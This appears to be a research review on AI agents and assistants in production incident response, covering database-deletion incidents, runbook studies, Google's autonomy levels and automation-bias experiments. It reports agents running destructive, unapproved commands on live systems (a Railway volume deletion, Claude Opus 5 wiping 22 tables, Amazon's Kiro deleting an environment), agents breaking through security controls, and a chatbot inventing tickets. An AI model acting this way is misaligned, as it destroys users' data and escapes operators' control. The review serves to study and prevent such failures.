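Crane published his account while the data was still missing. Railway later recovered all of it, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour window to both. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not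 make the choice obvious.

The agent could have looked up what the request would do. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume through the same request, and a Railway employee quoted the documentation in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026): "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." A careful agent could have written, "The staging credentials don't match. I could delete the volume, but that is permanent and I don't know whether production uses it. Which credentials should I use?" No outage was in progress, so waiting for Crane's answer would have done almost no harm.

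### Claude Opus 5 and the shadow database, July 2026

The evidence for the next case is thinner. *Incident 1676* (AI Incident Database, 2026) rests on a developer's Reddit post and two summaries of it. The most detailed news report is in Russian, *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026). The developer, who was reworking some pages of a personal website, connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

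The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`. Prisma manages changes to a database's structure, and a command named `diff` usually only compares two things. But to compare a folder of past changes with something else, Prisma first wipes a scratch database, called the "shadow database", and then replays the changes there. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database. Prisma dropped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated folder that lacked two of them. Users, reviews and nearly 130 catalog entries were lost. The command could not be undone, but the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

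Prisma's manual also warned of this danger. *About the shadow database* says that the shadow database is temporary and that using the main database's address for it might delete everything. An assistant that had read the page could have said, "This comparison erases whichever database I name as the shadow, so I need an empty one. Shall I create it?"

People make the same mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's support forum, azarapersi described running the same command with the address of a live business's database. The user had no backups, and Railway replied automatically that it could not restore the data. The command's design makes this mistake easy for anyone who judges the command by its name.

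Opus 5 behaved well after the damage. By Antipov's account, it stopped its work to check what had happened, then told the developer that the database was gone and that it was at fault, which let the developer start recovering at once. But the data would have been saved if Opus 5 had admitted, before the command ran, that it had not checked what the command does to a shadow database.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

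Amazon and its critics agree that the last case happened but disagree about most of the details. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that shows customers their spending. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervening, and called the resulting outages small but foreseeable. The engineers would normally have asked a second person to approve the changes, but they had not done so.

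Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer asked about it. Kiro asks for permission by default, but Amazon told the Financial Times that this engineer had broader access than expected. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

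The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon told its reporters that this incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". The dispute came up again in March, when Amazon reviewed a series of failures of its shopping site. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that CNBC said someone removed the reference before the review meeting. Amazon maintains that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

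Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible. Excess permissions explain why the deletion went through, but not why the agent chose to delete a working environment. Either a tighter role or a more cautious agent could have prevented the interruption. Before deleting the environment, a careful agent would have reported what depended on it, how long rebuilding it would take and whether a smaller change might fix the issue. Since Amazon has not said what the original issue was, outsiders can't tell whether one was available.

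### Whether agents should respond first

Cases like these have not settled how much freedom agents should have during outages. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should become the first responders. He says agents now write most code, but the on-call rotation hasn't changed. He wants them to triage alerts, investigate, repair what they can, and wake a person only for something new, with the evidence already collected. He expects most teams won't do this. He has also founded a company based on the idea.

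In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes being told at ten at night that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. He asked Claude, which found that they had disappeared when somebody switched on a feature that morning. Such a problem would once have taken him an hour. This is a company's account of its own product, and the problem involved software tests, where a wrong answer does less harm than on a live service.

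A day after Tane's post, Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, published a reply titled *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He argues that operations work consists of actions that keep a system in a healthy state, so an agent on call is a form of automatic control. In his view, a controller has to be complex to handle many different conditions, and AI agents are complex enough to handle a great many, but complexity also makes a controller's behavior hard for people to predict. Hochstein holds that unexpected behavior by complex control systems contributes to the worst failures, and he cites the crashes of Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX.

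He doesn't expect better models to solve this, since more capable agents may be even harder to predict. His example is the 2026 security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents broke through security controls to reach their goals, which he says would seem unreasonable in a colleague.

Hochstein predicts from this that agents will handle many incidents well, but will eventually face one that is too complex for them and make it worse by trying to repair it. People will join only after several failed repairs, and they will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done to the system since. They may even have to work against agents that keep making changes.

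No published case matches this prediction yet. GitLab's outage comes closest, though it involved no AI. The engineers changed two database settings, restarted the database, and then deleted the wrong directory, all while trying to fix a program that may only have been waiting. People can also make a fault worse, though a team usually has some idea of what its members have just tried.

Tane and Hochstein disagree most about whether an agent will recognize which incidents it should hand over, and Tane's plan depends on the agent doing so. The PocketOS agent didn't ask for help when the credentials didn't match, although the user was available and the matter wasn't urgent. Abdelwahab thinks an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, but Opus 5 stopped once it saw the damage. Two incidents are too few to show which behavior is more common.

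A team can reduce the risk without settling the argument by having the agent call a person after its first failed repair, before a second attempt makes the system harder to understand. Slides from a 2025 USENIX conference for reliability engineers propose stricter limits. Agents would have read-only access by default, and for any change the agent would have to show a preview, give a reason and link to a ticket, and a person would have to confirm. The slides also propose that the agent give a first hypothesis within 30 seconds and a source for every claim. Such an agent would still speed up diagnosis, where Tane's case is strongest, and it could not by itself cause the outage that Hochstein fears.

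### The limits of case reports

The cautious replies suggested above benefit from hindsight. It is now clear that the GitLab operator needed to check the server's name, but at 23:30 that was one of many things that might have been wrong. Research on hindsight among accident investigators supports this point. A fairer test is whether the same advice would be worth the delay every time an operator faces a similar command. Confirming the server's name before a deletion meets that test because it takes seconds, whereas laboratory tests for every router change would hold up many harmless ones. A rule for Rogers would have to single out changes to routing filters in advance, as Xona Partners say industry practice already did.

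The cases are also a skewed sample. Reporters and readers are much more interested in an AI that destroys a company's data than in one that suggests a bad command the router rejects. The cases include almost no harm from too much caution, because a slightly longer outage isn't newsworthy. The sources also have their own interests. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he wrote his account, and Railway and Amazon were defending their own products.

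The three AI cases are only indirect evidence about advice during outages. In each, an agent with control of a live system ran a command that no person had approved, and in at least two of them nothing was wrong with the service beforehand. The cases show that a written rule against destructive commands does not reliably stop an agent, but not how often operators would catch a bad suggestion if they read it before typing it.

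Above all, nobody has counted the changes that agents made without causing harm. Three harmful deletions would be alarming if agents had made a thousand changes to live systems, but very good if they had made a hundred million, and the published reports don't give the total. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test that statement, Amazon would have to publish how many changes its engineers and its agents make and how many of each go wrong.

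## How engineers respond to outages and use runbooks

Researchers who study responders at work look at the whole response, including the wrong guesses that engineers drop in time and the fixes that succeed, while case reports focus on the commands that went wrong. This research gives a better idea of the situation an assistant joins when someone consults it during an outage, and of how much a written runbook helps.

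### Eight engineers at Etsy

In his master's thesis, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, Allspaw (2015) studied one outage at Etsy, an online marketplace where he was then an executive. He used process tracing, which means working out from records what each person saw, thought and did. *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), a blog summary of the thesis, lists his material as chat transcripts, logs of the graphs that engineers opened, the times of alerts and code changes, and interviews in which he used the records to jog people's memories.

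At 1:06 p.m. on December 4, 2014, during the holiday shopping season, staff began reporting that Etsy's homepage was showing everyone the same trending items instead of a personal selection. By 1:18 engineers had noticed that requests to fill the page's sidebar had become very slow. At 1:24 they discussed whether a "featured shop" module was to blame. At 1:32 they traced the errors to a single closed shop, and four minutes later they found a link to that shop in a post on Etsy's blog. The site didn't cache the resulting error as it would a normal reply, so every page view sent a new request. The engineers unpublished the post and had the sidebar back by 2:15, without its blog section. They left that section off overnight to give themselves time to fix the code.

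In that time the eight engineers proposed five explanations, and they followed each with a search for evidence for or against it. Allspaw identified four rules of thumb in what they did:

1. Look first for a recent software change that coincides with the trouble.
2. If there is none, widen the search to anything that might contribute.
3. Choose the explanation that comes to mind most easily, because the symptoms match a recent outage or a memorably difficult one.
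4. When changing code, trust a colleague's review more than automated tests.

The engineers twice released a change without waiting for the tests to finish.

Allspaw reports no failure rates for these rules, and they can't be estimated from one outage. The Etsy timeline shows a limit of the first rule. The cause involved a closed shop and a blog post, which would not appear in any list of recent releases. The third rule works only when new outages resemble old ones. The fourth saves minutes, but the team can still miss a mistake that both the author and the reviewer make.

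Engineers also use the first rule to decide what to undo. Hochstein points out in *dear researchers* (2026) that responders reverse changes that coincide with the harm, on much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging. This is reasonable if the change is easy to reapply, as the inequality for checking first implies.

### What restored service in 152 severe incidents

*How to Fight Production Incidents* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examines severe incidents at a large cloud service. A slide deck of the same title (Satarin, 2023) identifies the service as Microsoft Teams and gives the figures for 152 incidents. This table ranks causes and remedies separately, so a cause and a remedy in the same row are not necessarily related.

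| Cause | Share | What restored service | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the code | 27.0% | Rollback | 22.4% |
| Failure of a service that Teams depends on | 16.4% | Change to infrastructure, such as added capacity | 21.1% |
| Infrastructure | 15.8% | External fix | 15.8% |
| Deployment error | 13.2% | Configuration fix | 13.2% |
| Configuration bug | 12.5% | Ad hoc fix | 11.8% |
| Database or network | 10.5% | Code fix | 7.9% |
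| Authentication | 4.6% | Nothing, the fault passed | 7.9% |

In 79% of the incidents, service came back without a code or configuration fix. This is the closest available figure for how often engineers mitigate an outage before repairing its cause, but it is probably too high. Some of the external fixes may have been full repairs by another team, and rolling back a faulty release removes the cause along with the symptoms. The figure also doesn't show whether the engineers knew the cause when they acted. Among incidents caused by software bugs, *What bugs cause production cloud incidents* (Liu et al., 2019) found that engineers resolved a lower share, 56%, without patching the faulty code.

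Rollback was the usual remedy, even where a direct fix sounds easy. Rollback ended 47% of the incidents that began with a configuration bug, while correcting the configuration ended 21%. Fixing code or configuration by hand also took significantly longer.

Ghosh and colleagues also studied what delayed mitigation. In about 30% of incidents, engineers already knew the cause but lost time to poor documentation and procedures, slow deployment or manual steps. A complex cause was the main source of delay in only 7%, though in another 28% the reason was unclear. But diagnosis can also be slow. Sruthi, Guo and colleagues (2024) sampled public incidents at the big cloud companies and found that debugging took up 62.5% of the disruption. An assistant could therefore help by finding the cause sooner and, once engineers know it, by finding the right page of the manual.

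### Surprise, fixation and latecomers

SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* describes a March 2017 meeting in New York where about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University compared failures that the three companies had dealt with. Each company chose its own case, and the responders had contained the failure in every one, so the report covers successful responses by skilled people.

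Even so, all of them had been surprised by their own systems. In one case a server became so slow that `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, took minutes. The engineers found nothing unusual on it and switched to a backup, which also slowed down. The cause was Logstash, a separate program that collects logs and had almost stopped accepting them. A tool on the server tried to log every command the engineers typed, so each command hung until that attempt timed out, and each check added to the load. The engineers considered a cause outside the server only late in the response. When they stopped Logstash, the server started normally.

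Looking in the wrong place is unavoidable when a system is this complicated. It becomes fixation when people keep believing one explanation after the evidence contradicts it. The best-known example is Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open in March 1979 and let cooling water escape. According to the presidential commission on the accident, a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. They saw the water level rising in one vessel and were convinced that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps replacing the lost water. The leak continued for more than two hours, until somebody closed a backup valve, reportedly at the suggestion of a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift.

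In another STELLA case, a service that tests new software stopped responding. The engineers shut down its worker machines and restarted it, then did so again when the trouble came back. Then they noticed errors involving the message queue, which an outside company hosted. The company's console showed the queue as healthy, and its staff assured the engineers that the problem was elsewhere. The engineers moved to a new queue anyway, which fixed the fault. An assistant that accepted the console's reading as proof would have talked them out of making this change.

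Newcomers can break a fixation, as the supervisor did, but someone has to stop working on the fault to brief them. The SNAFUcatchers found that experts who join late need to know what happened just before the trouble began, how it first appeared, what the team has investigated and what its attempted repairs did. An article in ACM Queue describes how a serious outage calls in many responders at once and how performance depends on coordinating them smoothly.

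An assistant needs the same history. It can read an hour of chat in seconds, much faster than a person can. But at all three companies responders also talked face to face, and nobody routinely recorded what they said. An assistant working from the chat alone may suggest a restart that the team tried ten minutes ago. It will also see the team's favorite theory before any evidence, so it is more useful as a newcomer if it checks the metrics and the list of changes before reading what the team believes.

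The pressure of an outage makes all this harder. The workshop's participants agreed that it can push people to take significant risks. They also judged any action much riskier when they didn't know the cause. In a case involving Apache, a web server program, an automatic update was disabling more machines every ten minutes. The engineers had to ask how many they could tolerate losing while they diagnosed the problem, because the longer a check took, the more machines the update could disable.

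### How good Microsoft's runbooks are

Most of the research on runbooks comes from Microsoft, which calls them troubleshooting guides. *AutoTSG* (Shetty, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company has more than 50,000 guides, used by over 60,000 engineers every month. The researchers tracked which guides engineers opened during incidents over four months, covering about 4,800 guides and, according to the published abstract, 17,000 incidents. Engineers used about 47% of the guides in at least two incidents and 8% in ten or more. Only 30 guides were linked to full outages, the most severe kind of incident.

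When Microsoft surveyed its engineers about being on call, they ranked the quality and coverage of the guides as the worst of 19 problems, ahead of the number of alerts. Shetty and colleagues sorted 428 comments that engineers had left on guides:

| Complaint or topic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Missing information | 32.2% |
| Broken link | 13.3% |
| Wrong or misleading information | 11.2% |
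| Hard to read | 10.3% |
| Awkward to use or badly formatted | 10.0% |
| Empty page | 7.2% |
| Out of date | 6.5% |
| Not relevant to the problem | 4.0% |
| Other | 5.1% |

These are shares of comments, mostly from dissatisfied people, so they don't mean that 11% of guides are wrong. Staleness is probably more common than 6.5%, because many broken links and some wrong commands must have worked when the author wrote them.

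For *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025), researchers and engineers read 92 frequently used guides line by line. Of the faults they found, 37% were unclear instructions, often steps that didn't describe the action or conditions with no number, such as "if latency is high" (an invented example). Another 27% involved database queries, typically ones with an old time range left in. An experienced engineer fills such gaps without noticing, but an assistant may guess and present the guess as part of the guide.

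Engineers resolve incidents faster when a guide exists. For incidents in Microsoft's two most severe classes, Shetty and colleagues found a mean resolution time of about 13 hours with a guide and 19 without. *Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that the average was 60% shorter with a guide in around 1,000 severe incidents, and *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) also found shorter times with a guide. But none of these comparisons was randomized, and teams write guides for faults they have seen before, which are easier to fix with or without a guide. The generative AI study adds that automatic monitors often include a link to the guide, and that incidents found by monitors end sooner than those reported by people. The guides probably help, but these figures can't show by how much.

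### Turning a guide into steps a machine can run

One of the guides in Mao and colleagues' study deals with a drop in a service's availability. The engineer first fills in a 51-line database query with 11 values from the incident report and runs it to find the most frequent error. If the error is a known one, the engineer stops there. Otherwise, the engineer checks whether a recent release changed the failing code. If so, the guide recommends a rollback. Finally, the engineer checks whether a service that this one depends on failed at the same time. If so, the ticket goes to that service's team, and if not, an engineer has to investigate without a guide.

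The other service caused about 73% of these incidents, but the guide puts that check last. An engineer who followed Etsy's first rule and suspected a recent change would usually have started in the wrong place too. The checks don't depend on one another, so an assistant can run them all at once.

StepFly, the system that Mao and colleagues built, prepares a guide before any incident occurs:

1. A language model marks unclear passages, and engineers revise the guide.
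2. A model turns the guide into a graph, in which each step leads to the next under stated conditions. The guide's authors check the graph.
3. A model extracts each database query as a template with blanks.
4. During an incident, a scheduler follows the graph and gives each step to an agent, which fills in the blanks, runs the query and reports the result.
5. An engineer reviews the conclusion and decides what to change.

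The agents mostly read logs and metrics, so a mistake wastes time but doesn't alter the service. The researchers tested StepFly on 80 past incidents and counted a run as successful only if the agent took the right path through the guide and reached the right conclusion. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, StepFly succeeded in 94% of runs, compared with 71% for a simple agent that had the same guides but no graph. The simple agent often announced its next step and then stopped, or wrote faulty queries. With a smaller model, StepFly's success rate fell to 84%. Running independent steps at the same time cut the time by between a third and 70%, in one case from 243 seconds to 72.

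The 94% applies to 15 guides that experienced engineers had thoroughly revised first. It shows that a model can follow good instructions, but not how well it would do with the original guides. Microsoft has also deployed a prototype, which runs hundreds of times a week for more than 70 teams. Mao and colleagues say it cut median mitigation time by 34%, but they don't describe how they made the comparison.

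Nissist, an earlier Microsoft system, breaks guides and records of past incidents into small pieces. Each piece contains a purpose, an action and links from the action's possible results to the next purpose. If an engineer types that service A has lost its connection to service B, Nissist finds the piece with the closest purpose and runs the query in it. If the query returns mostly zeros for the last half hour, the problem is real, and the link for that result leads to a check on whether other clusters are affected. When no piece matches, Nissist reports that the incident is beyond its scope.

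An and colleagues gave 20 engineers five incidents each, some to solve with Nissist and some by hand. Nissist handled 77% of the simple cases and 53% of the hard ones without human help, and reduced mitigation time by 99% and 95% respectively. Reductions that large call for caution, because five incidents is a very small sample and the researchers don't mention removing the records of those incidents from the material Nissist searched.

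Language models can also write the guides. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) generates them from engineers' comments on past incidents, and every command must match, character for character, one that an engineer typed. If an engineer wrote only that they had restarted the service, the guide must report the restart and note that the command is missing. This rule is a simple way to keep a model from inventing commands, and an assistant could apply it during an outage. It guarantees that an engineer once typed the command, but not that the command suits the current software version or the machine in question. Of the 26 engineers who rated the guides, 62% found them clear, 42% rated their accuracy positively and 23% rated their completeness positively. The paper also reports 2.3 times faster mitigation, but that figure appears to compare incidents with and without a linked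 guide, so it doesn't measure the effect of the generated guides.

### Nuclear plants and operating rooms

Other professions have used emergency procedures for longer. Before Three Mile Island, nuclear plant operators had to identify the type of accident and then open the matching procedure. If they misidentified it, they followed the wrong procedure. After the accident, American regulators required procedures based on symptoms. At Westinghouse reactors, the crew checks six safety functions in a fixed order, starting with whether the chain reaction has stopped and whether the core is being cooled. If one is failing, the crew follows a procedure to restore it, whatever the cause. The crew still uses instructions for specific accidents when it recognizes one, but restoring a seriously failing safety function takes priority.

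Google's generic mitigations are based on similar reasoning. For the ticket shop, a symptom-based runbook might begin, "If more than 10% of payments fail through one router and the other has spare capacity, move the payments there." The operator could follow this instruction without knowing about the filter.

The best experimental evidence for written steps in an emergency comes from surgery. *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013) tested 17 operating-room teams across 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. Each team used checklists in some crises, chosen at random, and worked from memory in the others. The teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps from memory and 6% with a checklist. Of the participants, 97% said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient.

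The trial avoids the main weakness of the Microsoft comparisons because the same teams faced crises with and without checklists. It also shows how much trained people forget under pressure. But the researchers had a checklist ready for every crisis they staged, so the result applies only to runbooks that are correct and fit the fault. They also measured completed steps, not patient survival. Similar exercises could be used to test AI assistants.

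### Faults that nobody foresaw

One objection to runbooks is that the worst outages are new. All three STELLA cases arose from unexpected interactions, and the SNAFUcatchers warn that checklists and decision trees that seem clear in the office can mislead people during a real incident. In the Logstash case, a guide for slow servers would have kept the engineers investigating the wrong machine.

Symptom-based procedures help because they don't require a diagnosis, but operators still need judgment. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) watched crews from two nuclear plants in 38 simulator runs. The crews had detailed procedures, but they sometimes had to work out for themselves what was happening in order to handle parts of the emergency that the procedures didn't fully cover.

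Such faults may also be less common than the STELLA cases suggest, because the companies picked cases that had taught them something, which favors surprises. In the Teams incidents, poor documentation and procedures alone delayed mitigation in 10.5%, more than complex causes did. The objection therefore supports dropping a runbook when its predictions fail, but gives little reason to start without one. Even a runbook made of fixed rules is a useful baseline, and *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes one among the methods it tests on simulated outages.

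### When the runbook fits, half fits or is missing

If a runbook covers the symptom, applies to the affected device and software version, and keeps producing the results it predicts, the assistant should mostly follow it. The assistant can fill in the queries, run independent read-only checks in parallel, and give the operator the next command exactly as written, with the runbook's name and last edit date. Adding alternatives would lose the benefit that Arriaga and colleagues measured. Before any change, the assistant should still confirm the target and how to undo the change, because an old command may have been safe only on the system it was written for.

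A runbook that partly fits the outage is more dangerous than one that doesn't fit at all, because the familiar parts make the rest look trustworthy. In the ticket shop, the runbook for failed payments might have been written when router B was a Cisco. The assistant should say something like, "This runbook matches the symptom, but its restore command is for Cisco and B is a Nokia. Its checks on payment errors and on A's spare capacity still apply. I don't have a verified restore command for B." The operator can then run those checks, move the payments to router A and look up the command afterward. If a step gives a result that the runbook doesn't mention, the assistant should point that out before going on, because it may be the first sign of a different fault.

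If there is no runbook, the assistant should say so in one sentence and follow the practice of experienced responders. It can list recent changes, including ones outside the software such as a closed shop or an expired certificate, and look for a reversible mitigation that works whatever the cause. It should keep a second explanation in mind and name an observation that would rule out the first. It should also keep a short record of the symptoms, checks and attempted repairs, so that an expert who joins later can start work without questioning the operator. After the outage, the assistant can turn this record into a draft runbook that includes only commands someone ran and marks any gaps, for an engineer to test before the next alert.

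## How engineers use an assistant's advice and its stated uncertainty

An honest warning helps only if the operator notices it and acts differently as a result. Companies that give their engineers assistants can report how good the advice was and whether outages became shorter, but they seldom record how engineers reacted to a particular statement. Laboratory experiments record this, but most of their participants were members of the public answering quiz questions.

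### A chatbot on a live exhibition network

One of the most detailed records of network engineers using an assistant comes from ShowNet, a network that engineers build each year for the Interop trade fair in Tokyo. In 2025 it had about 700 devices, including routers and switches from eight makers. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) covers two weeks in which 105 of the engineers used a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They were 27 experts who led the project, 41 junior engineers and 37 specialists from the vendors. The chatbot could search ShowNet's design documents, read the team's job tickets and run commands on routers and switches. The researchers had disabled configuration changes, so it could not reconfigure the network by mistake, though it could still mislead an engineer.

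Participants could rate any reply as helpful or faulty. They rated 389, of which 265 (68.1%) were positive.

| Type of request | Rated replies | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the state of devices | 61 | 77.0% |
| Explaining a technology | 84 | 70.2% |
| Analyzing a configuration | 161 | 68.9% |
| Troubleshooting | 46 | 58.7% |
| Managing the project | 32 | 50.0% |
| Other | 5 | 100.0% |

Troubleshooting is the closest of these tasks to handling an outage, but it received only 46 ratings. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 72%, so the chatbot may not have been worse at troubleshooting than at other work.

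The ratings cover only 9.7% of the chatbot's 4,007 replies, and people may rate mainly the replies that please or annoy them. They can also be wrong about what helped. The vendor specialists rated only 14 of 32 replies positively, a much lower share than the other groups. Nakamura and Eguchi think this is because the specialists had no proper briefing and asked for things the chatbot couldn't do, such as naming the product behind a device's network name. Or the specialists may have known their products well enough to catch errors that junior engineers missed, in which case the juniors' 69.8% positive rate overstates how good the replies were.

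The chatbot ran 1,427 commands, and the devices rejected 213 of them (14.9%) for syntax errors. Even the valid commands didn't always answer the operator's question. One participant asked whether an address was reachable. The chatbot couldn't test this from its own machine, so it ran the test from a router, where the test failed because of a routing problem. An operator who accepted that result without question might have looked for a fault at the address itself.

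The chatbot also presented false answers as fact. When a participant asked for basic commands for a Cisco 8000 series router, it wrote a configuration for Cisco's IOS XE operating system, but the 8000 series runs IOS XR, whose commands have a different structure. When another participant asked which tickets belonged to a certain organization, it listed tickets that did not exist. The researchers never found out why, since it could have looked up the real ones. During an outage, an invented ticket could lead an operator to believe that a colleague was already working on the fault.

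GPT-4.1 is now old, so later tests of command accuracy are a better guide to current models. ShowNet is still a useful record of what engineers ask for and how easily a false answer can pass for a real one.

### What Google describes and what it has measured

*AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, 2026), Google's account of AI in its own operations, describes several tools that give advice. When an alert fires, a group of agents with read-only access spends about two minutes collecting related anomalies, recent releases and similar past incidents. The agents attach their findings to the alert, with links to the source data, and Google wants them to supply verifiable facts instead of speculation. Once an engineer declares an incident, another tool adds a single hypothesis about the cause and suggests steps to verify it.

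A single hypothesis is quick to read, but it could lead engineers to fixate on it, as operators did at Three Mile Island. The verification steps protect against this only if at least one of them could prove the hypothesis wrong.

Google divides its tools into five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing beyond automated monitoring | Investigate, decide and act |
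| L1 | Investigates and suggests | Choose the action and carry it out |
| L2 | Also carries out the action | Approve each plan first |
| L3 | Acts without approval in well-defined cases | Handle new situations |
| L4 | Plans several steps, watches the results and changes course | Set the limits |

AI Operator, an agent that responds first to alerts, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. It can't change anything directly, so it sends each proposed mitigation to a separate control system, which does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for other changes in progress. If the risk seems high, the control system downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. Engineers can also pause every agent at once.

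All of this describes a design, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say how often the control system has stopped a harmful action or how often engineers reject a proposal. AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but its success rate isn't public. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) follows an engineer and an AI agent from the alert to the postmortem. Because the incident is simulated, the article illustrates the work but doesn't measure it.

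Google reports that the single hypothesis cut the mean time to mitigation by 10% in an A/B test, which compares similar cases with and without a tool. Dashboards that collect the relevant graphs and automated checks on one page cut it by about 44% for the incidents they support, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain how they made that comparison. They give no sample size or margin of error for either figure.

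The 10% is the more trustworthy figure because it comes from an A/B test. But it is an average, so it could combine many incidents in which the hypothesis saved time with a few in which a wrong one caused a long delay. To separate these cases, Google would have to publish how often the hypothesis is right and how long responders take when it is wrong.

### Newer results from other companies

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates incidents in Meta's recommendation and ranking systems and leaves every mitigation to people. In the investigations that Meta could score, Diviner found the exact cause in 45% and a useful direction, such as the right subsystem, in 60%. It found the exact cause of 55% of infrastructure, hardware and network faults but only 25% of faults caused by Meta's experiments with changes.

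An operator who knows only that a diagnosis has a 45% chance of being right should usually check it before acting on it. Skipping a two-minute check saves time on average only if a mistake would waste less than about 3.6 minutes (2 ÷ 0.55).

Diviner labels each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved. A query can change the label only if it ran properly on the right system and covered the right period. A timeout or a refused request does not count as evidence. Without this rule, an agent that couldn't read a log might report that the log contained no errors.

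Incidents in which engineers used Diviner took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation. The comparison was not randomized, and Ghosh and colleagues at Meta acknowledge that the incidents, staffing and monitoring may also have differed. The reduction was between 0 and 10% for groups whose experts had not written instructions for their own services. Diviner typically needed seven minutes to produce its first useful hypothesis, so an experienced engineer may be faster when the fault is familiar.

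A diagnosis can sound careful and still be wrong, even when the assistant has made nothing up. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026), a field report from November, follows the coding agent Claude Code through eight database incidents at a company that sends marketing messages for its clients. Five of the faults arose only when many processes used the database at once. In all five, the agent began with an explanation that it later withdrew, and in one it went through six explanations. Most of the wrong explanations led to a repair that the team had to deploy before anyone could see that it didn't work.

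Pinto found that these guesses fitted everything the agent had seen, but the agent could see little. It could write a query for the live database, but a person had to run it, and by then the lock blocking other processes might have been released. An accurate flag would have been "This fits the logs, but I can't see which process holds the lock." Pinto directed the agent himself and had no comparison group. An open-weight DeepSeek model handled about 79% of the calls, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

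Engineers can like an assistant even when there is no proof that it helps. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, gave eight on-call engineers at Amazon Web Services an assistant that searched their runbooks. Over 17 weeks it commented on 232 tickets, typically within 36 seconds. The engineers praised it and wanted to keep it. But the average time to resolve an automated alarm ranged from less than a day in some weeks to almost 13 days in another, and there was no control group, so these figures don't establish whether the assistant made any difference.

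### Evidence that engineers can check

Engineers are more willing to use an assistant if they can see the evidence for its conclusions. *Log-Insight* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool whose users at first hesitated to act on its summaries during outages. The tool's reports include the figures behind every hypothesis. In one example, one server's address appeared in 15.3% of the error logs and in none of the logs of successful requests. Engineers could confirm such figures in the log database before acting, and the operations team said this was the main reason they adopted the tool.

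*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar preference at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment. Six employees read AI-written reports on two failed overnight tests. They valued the log excerpts even when they rejected the diagnosis, because the excerpts gave them a place to start. They also liked the suggested next steps, but found the account of the model's reasoning long, unnatural and of little use.

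The reports also stated the model's confidence, which nobody had calibrated and the employees found hard to interpret. They still wanted low or medium confidence to appear near the top. They would have preferred the separate lists of assumptions and limitations to be hidden at first. This suggests that an assistant should put the one limitation that affects the next decision at the top and leave the rest for later. These findings come from six employees and two test failures, which is a small basis for design rules, and none of the employees was handling an outage while reading.

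### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence, including one's own knowledge. It can make people follow wrong advice or miss a problem that the system didn't mention. One Westermo employee worried that if a report marks part of a log as normal, an engineer may never look there.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured how far wrong advice can mislead people. They asked 404 participants recruited online to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The others also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers without hedging were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. On the questions it got right, its answers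 raised accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5%.

In this experiment, a wrong answer therefore did about three times as much harm as a right answer did good, so the AI would have to be right about 75% of the time before people were better off using it. The threshold would differ for other tasks and would be lower for questions people can't answer alone.

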